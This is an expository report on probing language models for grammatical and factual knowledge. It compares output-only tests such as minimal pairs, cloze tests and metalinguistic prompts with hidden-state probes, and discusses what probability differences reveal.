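# Probing Language Models Without Retraining: What Black-Box Tests Reveal and What Requires Access to Hidden States

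## What a probing task is and what a tester can see

A probing task tests whether a language model has one specific piece of knowledge or ability, such as the ability to tell a singular subject from a plural one. Ordinary benchmarks measure performance on a whole job, such as translation or school mathematics, which a model can do well or badly for many reasons. A probing task is narrow enough that its result bears on only one ability.

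Researchers need such tests because they can read every number in a language model, often billions of them, and still not be able to tell from them alone whether the model has learned a rule of grammar or only a pattern that resembles one.

A tester can run a probing task in two main ways. In an output-only test, the tester gives the model text and studies only its output. The other way is to read the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, usually with the help of a small trained classifier called a probe. Output-only tests work on almost any model, including commercial models whose owners keep the internals private. Judging how much these tests can establish about the internals is harder, and requires understanding what happens between input and output.

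### From a sentence to a probability

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the sentence prefix "The keys to the cabinet" to explain why subject-verb agreement makes a good test. The next verb should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural. But the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue with "is".

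A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ran prefixes of this exact form through Pythia-1b, an open research model that splits the prefix into five tokens. Pythia-1b replaces each token with a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, and sends the vectors through 16 layers.

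Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how anything about "keys" can reach the position of "cabinet". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector that was already there, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it out:

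hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

A hidden state is the vector a model produces for one token after one layer. For a prefix of five one-token words, a 16-layer model produces 80 hidden states of 2,048 numbers each, or 163,840 numbers in total.

For the next word, the model uses only the final hidden state at the last token. It normalises that vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The logit of "are", its raw score, is the final hidden state times the column for "are", as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

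probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Finally, software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token.

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates what is visible at each point. It has two layers, hidden states of three numbers each and a vocabulary of four verbs, and it skips the normalising step. The column for "are" is (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) and the column for "is" is (1, 0.5, 0.5).

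| Stage, at the token "cabinet" | Invented values | What the tester must have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Vector before layer 1 | (0, 1, 1) | Hidden states |
| Hidden state after layer 1 | (1, 1, 0.5) | Hidden states |
| Hidden state after layer 2 | (2, 1, −1) | Hidden states |
| Logits | are 4, were 3, is 2, was 1 | Full output distribution |
| Probabilities | are 0.64, were 0.24, is 0.09, was 0.03 | Full output distribution, or part of it |
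| Emitted word | are | Text |

The logit of "are" is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 4. The log-probabilities of "are" and "is" are −0.44 and −2.44, so they differ by 2, as the logits do. The differences always match because softmax followed by a logarithm subtracts the same constant from every logit. A tester who has log-probabilities can therefore recover the difference between any two logits, but not the logits themselves, because logits of 14, 13, 12 and 11 would have produced the same probabilities.

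The upper rows contain information that is missing from the output. Multiplying the vector before layer 1 by the two columns gives "is" a lead of 1 over "are". After layer 1 they tie, and after layer 2 "are" leads by 2. In this toy model, the scores first favor the verb that agrees with "cabinet" and end up favoring the one that agrees with "keys". A tester could not detect this shift from the emitted word or the four probabilities. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) applies the same procedure to real models, passing hidden states from the middle layers through the model's output head.

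### Levels of access

What a tester can learn depends on which of these numbers the tester gets. From least to most, the levels are:

- Emitted text. The tester sends a prompt and receives words. Repeating the prompt with random sampling gives an estimate of the probabilities, but a rough one. A hundred draws pin down the 0.64 in the example to within about 0.1 either way, and a token with a probability of one in ten thousand will probably not turn up at all.
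- Log-probabilities of a few top tokens. The tester also receives scores for the likeliest next tokens. Providers cut this list at different lengths, as *Diff Mining* (2026) notes in a discussion of comparing models before and after fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights). If the list stops at five and "is" ranks ninth, the tester learns only that "is" scored no higher than the fifth token.
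- The full output distribution. The tester receives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and so can compare any two words. The tester can also score a whole string, since its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.
- Hidden states. The tester can read the vectors at the inner layers.
- Weights with gradients. The tester has the whole model, can calculate how a small change to any number inside it would alter the output, and can overwrite a hidden state halfway through the computation to see what happens.

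In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare the two ends of this scale to crash-testing a car and inspecting all its components.

These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but authors draw the lines between them differently. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count both sampling probabilities and the activity of inner neurons as grey-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count log-probabilities and logits as grey-box, along with fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. But Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, call a method "completely black-box" when it uses the probabilities of the top tokens, and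 count the full set of logits as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as access without weights, activations or intermediate computations, so it could include log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean access to server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, rather than to probabilities.

So the term "grey-box" is not very informative by itself. Here, black-box access means that the tester can choose inputs and see outputs, as text or probabilities, but cannot see weights or internal activity. Log-probabilities count as black-box because the network outputs a distribution, and a word is chosen from it in a later step. What a test can measure still depends heavily on whether the tester sees text or probabilities, so the level of access needs to be stated beside each result.

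### Two early kinds of test

Work on hidden vectors and work on predictions both took shape around 2016, mostly on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied networks that compress a sentence into a single vector. They trained classifiers to recover three things from the vector: how long the sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. Given LSTM vectors with enough dimensions, the classifiers identified the sentence's length (in eight bins) 82% to 87% of the time. More surprisingly, they were right 45% to 65% of the time using a plain average of word vectors, while always guessing the most common bin would score about 20%. This is probably because averaging more words tends to produce a vector of smaller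 magnitude, so the vector's size reflects the sentence's length without any training.

Two years later, in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues extended the approach to ten properties, including verb tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. They used "probing task" to mean a classification problem of this kind, a narrower sense than this report's. They also noted that the method works with any architecture that produces a sentence vector.

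Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million subject-verb agreement problems from Wikipedia and checked whether a language model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Their small model erred in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, where several nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. A far larger Google model got 28.5% wrong on sentences with one such noun. They concluded that training on word prediction was not enough to learn agreement.

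That conclusion no longer holds. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence in 94.8% of pairs. The tests are still in use, however. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (November 2026) combined probes built from the 2016 agreement sentences with behaviour scores from BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two strings that differ in one controlled respect, one acceptable and one not.

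### What "no retraining" can mean

Testers often advertise a method as needing no retraining. They may mean that they don't fine-tune the model, so its weights don't change. They may instead mean that they don't add a task head, a new output layer with its own answers, such as SINGULAR and PLURAL, or that they don't train a probe.

For one experiment in their 2016 agreement study, Linzen and colleagues trained a network from the start to label prefixes as singular or plural, with a small classifier on top and about 121,500 training examples. It erred in only 0.83% of cases, which shows what an LSTM can learn when it is given the labels. To test what their language model had picked up from ordinary text, they used no labels or added parts and checked only whether P(are) was greater than P(is).

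Training a probe leaves the model unchanged. Conneau and colleagues trained each classifier on 100,000 sentences without adjusting the encoder that produced the vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, likewise describes the original model as trained once and then used only to generate representations. A task head trained on top of a frozen model is mechanically the same as a probe on its last layer, but has a different purpose. Since neither output-only tests nor hidden-state methods require retraining the model, the absence of retraining does not distinguish them.

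A test is black-box if the tester observes only the model's outputs, whether or not the test involves training a classifier. Reading middle layers through the model's own output head trains nothing, but it requires access to hidden states. Sam and colleagues trained a classifier using outputs alone. After a model answered a question, they asked it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it thought its answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "yes" each time. They then trained a linear classifier on those probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right. For GPT-4o-mini on school mathematics problems, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.73, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one and 0.5 is guessing.

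### What a result can support

Interpretive power is the range of claims about a model's internal representation and computation that a result can support. If a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the result supports a claim about the model's behaviour on this input. It is equally consistent with a model that tracks the subject and one that matches the verb to the first noun. Testing more sentences can rule out the first-noun rule, so output-only tests have some interpretive power, but they work by eliminating explanations.

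If a probe can read "plural" from the hidden state at "cabinet", the information is present at that point, but Belinkov cautions that the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) did this with prompts of the keys-and-cabinet type in six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, flipping the part of the last token's hidden state that tracked number and measuring the effect on the verb. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced the subject's number in Gemma 2B to one attention head, a single unit within a layer's attention mechanism, which writes the number along one direction that later neurons read. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025)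 found that hidden states can also hold information about correct continuations that the model does not produce.

Output-only tests need very little access and carry over easily from one model to the next, but they mainly support claims about behaviour. Researchers can support claims about a model's internals with hidden-state methods, which require access to the hidden states and have to be adapted to each architecture.

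Yao and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b through both its outputs and its internal activity. Early in training, at step 2,000, the model got 99.0% of the agreement pairs right, with an average log-probability gap of 3.21 between the right verb and the wrong one. By the final step, 143,000, the figures were 94.8% and 3.48. Although these scores changed little, the attention heads responsible did change. Two heads in the last layer carried the subject's number at first, but by step 18,000 a different head, two layers earlier, had become the most important. In the finished model, replacing the activity of that head and 18 neurons with its average cut the gap from 3.48 to 0.76. The behavioural scores required only two probabilities per sentence, while finding the final circuit required the model's weights, gradients and a series of judgement calls by hand, for one grammatical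 rule in one model.

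## How models are probed through their outputs alone

The behavioural scores for Pythia-1b came from comparing a correct verb with an incorrect one at a single position. Testers can extend the same comparison to whole sentences, facts and questions asked in words. These methods need different levels of access, and each can fail in a different way.

### Minimal pairs

The tester runs both sentences of a minimal pair through the model and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each. The model passes the pair if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Its score is the share of pairs it passes, so guessing earns 50%. Here is one pair with invented log-probabilities:

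| Token | "The cats annoy Tim." | "The cats annoys Tim." |
|---|---|---|
| The | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| cats | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| annoy / annoys | −9.0 | −11.5 |
| Tim | −8.0 | −7.6 |
| . | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | −27.5 | −29.6 |

The acceptable sentence's total is higher by 2.1, which makes the sentence about eight times as probable, so the model passes. Both sentences have a probability of around one in a trillion, but the rarity of "cats" lowers both totals equally and so doesn't affect the comparison. The next section discusses why a higher probability can count as knowledge of grammar. The tester needs log-probabilities for tokens of their own choosing, including unlikely ones such as "annoys", which a list of the top few next tokens will often leave out.

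The pair comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the standard English collection, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Each set isolates one contrast, and the sets fall into 12 categories. Some test simple agreement, as above. Others test subtler contrasts, such as why "The truck has clearly tipped over" is fine but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a script filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. Human judges agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time by majority vote and 88.6% individually. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and a simple model that uses only the previous four words scored 61.2%.

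Templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for implausible meanings and low structural diversity. Warstadt and colleagues' answer to the first criticism is that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. The second is harder to dismiss, because a model could pass 1,000 sentences with the same structure and fail on sentences with a different one.

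A model can also pass a pair for the wrong reason. Warstadt and colleagues use the example "The cats are numerous". Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a log-probability of −1.5 and "are" −2.0, so it prefers the wrong verb. If "numerous" then scores −11 after "are" and −14 after "is", the totals are −13 for the sentence with "are" and −15.5 for the one with "is", and the model still passes. Linzen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the two verbs after the shared prefix, but this works only when a single word determines which sentence is grammatical.

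Word frequency and token length cause more serious problems. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 Ukrainian sentence pairs. In standard Ukrainian, a name changes form when used to address someone, so "Olezhe, come in" is correct and "Oleh, come in" is not. The models averaged 95.1% on subject-verb agreement but 15.3% on these forms of address, far below the 50% expected by chance. The correct forms are on average 0.46 tokens longer, and each extra token adds another negative number to the sentence's total score.

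Dividing each total by its number of tokens raised the average on forms of address to 32.3%. One model with extra training on Ukrainian text went from 56% to 95% on the same pairs. Babarytskyi and colleagues take that 95% as evidence that the other models really do favor the wrong form, since a measurement artefact would have lowered every model's score. That is plausible for the multilingual models, which still averaged only 22.7% after the correction. But the model with extra Ukrainian training gained 39 points from a change of formula, so its score depends on the formula too. The correction also lowered the average in every other category, including agreement, which fell to 88.6%.

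### Cloze tests

For factual knowledge, testers more often use cloze tests. They blank out one item in a sentence, as in "Dante was born in ___", and check how highly the model ranks the right answer. The usual score is accuracy at k, the share of sentences for which the right answer is among the model's k most probable candidates. Computing it requires the model's probabilities for all the candidates. A tester who can see only the model's text can check only whether its first answer is right.

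An expert can write a template, such as "[name] (born ___)", and insert thousands of names into it, or a tester can blank out a word in an existing sentence. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, using 16 models and 10 datasets, four built from templates and six from natural text. The models were small, with at most 355 million parameters, and were of the BERT type, which fills a blank using the words on both sides of it and needs its own scoring method.

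Two of the collections, Google-RE and T-REx, offered the same facts as both natural sentences and templates. On Google-RE, the models put the right answer first 9.4% of the time with natural sentences and 2.5% of the time with templates. On T-REx, the figures were 21% and 11%. Switching from natural sentences to templates also changed the models' rankings. RoBERTa-base rose from 12th to 7th on Google-RE, and RoBERTa-large fell from 7th to 12th on T-REx.

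So the template scores probably understate what the models know, but the natural sentences may overstate it. The wording of "Tan Jiexi (born December 2, ___ in Shenzhen, China)" makes it almost certain that the answer is a year. The sentences also come from Wikipedia, which was part of the general-purpose models' training data, so a model may be completing a sentence it has memorised.

When models fail on templates, they typically give much the same answer whatever name the tester inserts. Shaier and colleagues found this far more often with templates than with natural text, and the models that did it least tended to score highest. Accuracy also depends on the list of candidates. When the researchers lengthened it from 303 to 8,827 entries on one dataset, the same models' average accuracy on the same questions fell from 17% to 8.7%.

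Spelling can also distort a cloze score. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, describes how a model's probability for one answer splits across variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS". If "Paris" gets 0.30, "paris" 0.25 and "London" 0.35, London ranks first even though the two spellings of Paris total 0.55. Katz tries to limit the problem by fixing the answer format. In one version, the model rates a statement from 1 to 5, and the tester compares the probabilities of the five digits. Nearly equal probabilities indicate uncertainty.

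### Metalinguistic prompting

The tester can also use a metalinguistic prompt to ask the model whether a sentence is good English, or which of two sentences is better. The tester can score the reply from its text alone. A tester who has log-probabilities can instead use the logit margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO for the first question, or the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" for the second.

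The characteristic failure is answering by position. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked about every Ukrainian pair twice, swapping the two sentences, and measured how often a model picked the same sentence both times. A model that chose letters at random would do so about half the time. Ten of the 19 models picked the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs, because they almost always named the same letter. The four models above 60% were all instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on examples of requests and good replies. No base model, meaning one without such training, reached 20%.

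Log-probabilities can be informative even when a model answers "A" regardless of the order of the sentences. Suppose the log-probability margin in favor of the acceptable sentence is +3 when that sentence is A and −2 when it is B. The text output is "A" both times, so it doesn't show a lean towards either sentence. Averaging the two margins cancels the pull towards A and leaves +0.5, a slight lean towards the acceptable sentence.

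The base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% on averaged margins but picked the same sentence both times on only 19% of pairs. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute the 84.6% to the model's positional preference. But a constant preference for one letter cancels in the average and should leave a score near 50%. It seems more likely that the model was weakly sensitive to the sentences themselves, and that its text answers would mostly have hidden this.

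### Changing the input and watching the output

Testers can also alter an input the model has already answered and see whether the answer changes. They might delete part of the context, mask certain words or shuffle the word order. The score is the size of the change, for instance the drop in accuracy or the share of answers that flip. The method requires only the model's output text, so it works on closed models.

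Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, studied how five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, label a writer's personality. They compared the models' labels with the writers' own questionnaire results, first using the full text and then masking topical and demographic words, which left mainly function words and words about emotion and thought. In students' introductions to an online course, the labels for extraversion were somewhat related to the questionnaire results, but less so after masking. In other cases, a relation remained after masking. Testers can use such results to learn which words are sufficient for a prediction, and this can help people decide whether to trust the labels.

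Harbison and Goel, citing Feng and colleagues (2018), caution that a model's behaviour on altered inputs may not faithfully reflect how it reached its original prediction. The model runs a new computation on each altered input.

Deleting a word may not reveal that the model relied on it, because another word can provide the same cue. In "Many keys to the cabinet", both "many" and "keys" signal a plural verb. Even if the model relied on "many" in the full sentence, it may still rank "are" highest after "many" is deleted, because "keys" is enough to signal the plural. A tester could then wrongly conclude that the model ignores "many".

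Testers can also make the opposite mistake. Shuffled or heavily masked text is unlike most of the model's training data, so the output may change because the input is strange, whether or not the missing words mattered. Shortening an input can also make a task too easy to be informative. If a model continues "The keys" with "are", it may be matching the verb to the subject or to the nearest noun, since "keys" is both. The result doesn't show which one the model used when it continued "The keys to the cabinet".

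Shuffling is more informative for testing whether word order matters at all. In some minimal pairs, the unacceptable sentence simply reorders the words of the acceptable one. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, found that every combination of model and scoring method they tried struggled with such pairs.

### Direct measurement against metalinguistic prompting

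Minimal pairs and prompts can test the same grammatical rule with the same sentences, so testers need to know whether the two methods give the same result. Hu and Levy (2023) made the first systematic comparison in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For the prefix "The keys to the cabinet", direct measurement compares the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. In the metalinguistic version, the prompt quotes the prefix and asks which word is most likely to come next, and the tester compares the probabilities of the same two words as answers. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give identical probabilities both times.

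Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. In four tasks, the models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the" followed by "arrow" or "interview"), judge sentences one at a time, and pick the better of two sentences. For each task, they used one direct measurement and three prompts that were progressively less like ordinary word prediction.

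Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every case. The correlation between direct and prompted scores weakened as the prompts and tasks became less like plain word prediction. Prompting worked better when both sentences of a pair were presented together than when each was presented alone.

Part of the gap on single sentences came from the scoring rule. To get full marks, a prompted model had to give "Yes" more probability than "No" for the good sentence and less for the bad one. Direct measurement required only that the good sentence rank above the bad one. A prompted model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the good sentence and 0.7 for the bad one ranked them correctly but got half marks.

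Ide and colleagues removed this handicap by comparing the two "Yes" probabilities with each other. Prompting then beat sentence probability on BLiMP for five of six models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 88.9% with prompts and 77.1% with sentence probability. The exception was the base version of the same model, which scored 73.6% with prompts and 79.6% with sentence probability. However, the comparison needs log-probabilities, so a tester who saw only text could not get these results. When the models had to output A or B instead, they scored between 76.5% and 82.5%, about the same range as with sentence probability.

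### Task demands and small models

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) took an explanation for such gaps from child psychology. A young child who has an ability may still fail a test of it because the question is confusing or the answer is hard to say. Psychologists call these difficulties task demands. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards objects that an adult names, well before they can name anything themselves. Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones.

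They tested 13 open base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two of their comparisons set metalinguistic prompts against direct measurement, one for predicting the last word of a passage and one for grammar. The other two set free answers against a choice between fixed options, using number puzzles and trick questions. For everything except word prediction, where they subtracted log-probabilities, they measured the gap in log odds:

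demand gap = log odds of success on the easier format − log odds of success on the harder format

Suppose a hypothetical model gets 80% of answers right when measured directly and 60% when prompted. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so its demand gap is the difference, 0.98.

The gap between the easier and harder formats narrowed as models grew, and the interaction between size and format was statistically significant in every domain except the trick questions. The evidence for grammar is weaker (p = 0.046). Two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, scored near chance on the grammar prompts at every size tested, so their gaps hardly changed. Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on word prediction and number puzzles at ten points during its training, and its abilities appeared earlier in the easier format.

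If a small model fails a prompt that a large one passes, the two may differ in grammatical knowledge or only in their ability to handle the question. A plot of prompted scores against model size could, for example, show an ability "emerge" at 10 billion parameters when direct measurement would have detected it at 1 billion.

### Why a failed prompt is weak evidence

To answer a metalinguistic prompt correctly, a model must interpret the question, distinguish the good sentence from the bad one, apply that distinction to a quoted sentence and attach the right label to its answer. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these steps failed.

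Failing a confusing question is only weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule. Suppose a model without the rule always fails the test, and the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model being tested has learned it. If a model with the rule fails only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the tester's estimate to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. But if the question is confusing enough that a model with the rule fails 60% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%.

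For this reason, Hu and Levy objected to conclusions other researchers had drawn from prompts alone. Katzir (2023), for example, asked ChatGPT to compare the well-formedness of two sentences and used its answers to argue that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Direct measurement might have given the same result, but prompting alone could not establish whether it would.

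A pass is harder to explain away, at least if the model gives the right answer in both orders. Even then, the model may be relying on something other than what it uses to write. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran both kinds of test on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy was good on both tests, but the answers from one agreed only weakly with those from the other, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

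Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. The answers did not match the model's own probabilities any better. Prompted answers are therefore probably not reports of those probabilities, and should not be treated as a noisy version of direct measurement.

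### What happens with newer and larger models

Hu and Levy's ranking of the two methods does not hold for all models. Among the models Song and colleagues tested, direct measurement was more accurate below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate from 70 billion up. This fits Hu and Frank's account, since larger models should handle the demands of a question better.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages, using 121,305 minimal pairs that test agreement. They compared base models with post-trained ones, which were trained further to turn them from text predictors into assistants. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest model in each of six families.

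| Model | Base, direct | Base, prompted | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 |

On average, direct measurement still scores higher than prompting, by about 12 points for base models and 9 for post-trained ones. The base models' direct scores fall within 9 points of each other, while their prompted scores spread over 30, so much of what prompting measured was evidently the ability to answer this kind of question. Chen and Jumelet asked about each pair in only one order and balanced the position of the correct answer across the benchmark. A model that always answers "1" would therefore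 score about 50%, which is close to what Llama 3 and TinyAya scored.

Post-trained Gemma 4 is the exception, with prompting ahead by 6 points. This lead arose because the direct score fell by more than 9 points from the base model's, while the prompted score was no better. Chen and Jumelet interpret such drops as grammatical ability lost in post-training. But they scored base models on plain text and post-trained models on the same sentences inside a chat format, so some of the drop may reflect how odd an isolated sentence is as a turn in a conversation.

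The two methods gave more similar results in languages with little text online, because direct measurement scored not far above chance there, which left prompting little room to score lower. Post-trained models averaged 94.5% by direct measurement in the seven best-resourced languages and 62.5% in the least-resourced group. Adding a short statement in the target language before each sentence, such as "This is a sentence in German", raised direct scores. The average for base models rose from 81.9% to 84.0%, and post-trained models in low-resource languages gained the most.

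The gap between direct measurement and prompting can nearly disappear once testers exclude models that choose answers by their position. Of the four models that passed Babarytskyi and colleagues' order check, three showed no significant difference between the two methods. The fourth, an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, was right only by direct measurement on 10.4% of pairs and only when prompted on 6.9%.

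Outside grammar, direct measurement may work less well than prompting. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested whether models infer from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent. The direct method compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as the next sentence. It mostly scored lower than prompting, and it scored very low for the Qwen2 models.

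The models may still have made the inference. People seldom spell out what they have just implied, so a sentence that follows logically may still be unlikely to come next. The correct option is also one word longer, which lowers its total probability. The probability of the right verb is a fairly direct measure of whether a model handles agreement, but probability is a much less direct measure of whether it understands an implied meaning, and a plain question may test that better.

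### The case for prompting

Prompting has other advantages. *BLiMP*'s human judges chose between two sentences, so giving a model the same choice in a prompt allows a more natural comparison with people. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about native speakers, but adds that the method assumes a model can answer basic questions, which many small base models cannot. Hu and Levy note that some questions, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical, would be hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities. Prompting also lets linguists without programming experience run their own tests.

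Prompting is often the only option. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes it as useful where probabilities and weights are not public, but treats a model's ability to say whether a sentence is grammatical as separate from whether the model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Access to probabilities can also disappear during a project. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

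A tester who sees only a model's text can still guard against the worst errors. Asking every question in both orders takes one extra query per question and shows whether the model is choosing answers by their position. Including an easy control, such as simple agreement, helps show whether the model can handle the question format. If a model passes the control and answers consistently but still fails on the rule being tested, the failure is considerably stronger evidence than a single wrong answer would be.

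## What a difference in probability says about a model's knowledge

A model that gives "The cats annoy Tim" eight times the probability of "The cats annoys Tim" has passed one minimal pair. Testers usually conclude that a model that passes many such pairs knows the rule of agreement. This conclusion needs an argument, because a sentence can be improbable for many reasons besides bad grammar. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" (Futrell, 2026, *What can language models tell us about language?*).

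Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, supply the missing argument and work out when it holds.

### A message and a chance of error

They start from how text comes about. A writer has a message and puts it into words, either correctly or with an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over every message m that could lie behind it, and over g, which is 1 if the writer followed the grammar and 0 if not:

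P(s) = sum over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

From right to left, the terms are how common the message is, how often people get its wording right or wrong, and how likely they are to end up with this exact string. To get from the formula to minimal pairs, Hu and colleagues need several premises:

1. Each message has exactly one correct wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, so they treat the choice between the two as part of the message.
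2. Errors are rare, and roughly equally rare whatever the message.
3. A string with an error in it stays close to the correct wording, and each further error makes it much less probable.
4. The model has learned a reasonably accurate distribution over real text.
5. The bad string in a pair is one error away from the good one, and is most likely an attempt at the same message.

Given this, the log-probability of the good string is approximately log P(m), and that of the bad string is approximately log P(m) + log ε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate. Subtracting one from the other removes log P(m), so the difference depends only on the error. A model whose probabilities did not depend on whether the wording was correct would show no consistent difference.

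This also means that the size of the gap reflects how rare an error is in text, which may have little to do with how badly it breaks a rule. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* points out that people often write things like "The key to the cabinets are", so this account would lead us to expect a small gap for that error. According to Futrell, GPT-2 makes "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty".

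### The moon example

Hu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the eight strings made by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". But people on Earth rarely have reason to mention several moons, and GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

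This can happen in a model that handles agreement well. Suppose, for example, one message in a thousand is about the moon emerging, one in a million is about several moons emerging, and any particular error occurs once in 200 attempts.

| String | Most likely origin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | One moon, correct wording | 1,000 in a million |
| The moon emerge | One moon, one error | 5 in a million |
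| The moons emerge | Several moons, correct wording | 1 in a million |

For the one-moon message, the correct wording is 200 times as probable as the incorrect one, but the incorrect wording is still five times as probable as the grammatical "The moons emerge". A tester who compared those two strings would mark the model wrong, even though the difference reflects its knowledge that Earth has one moon.

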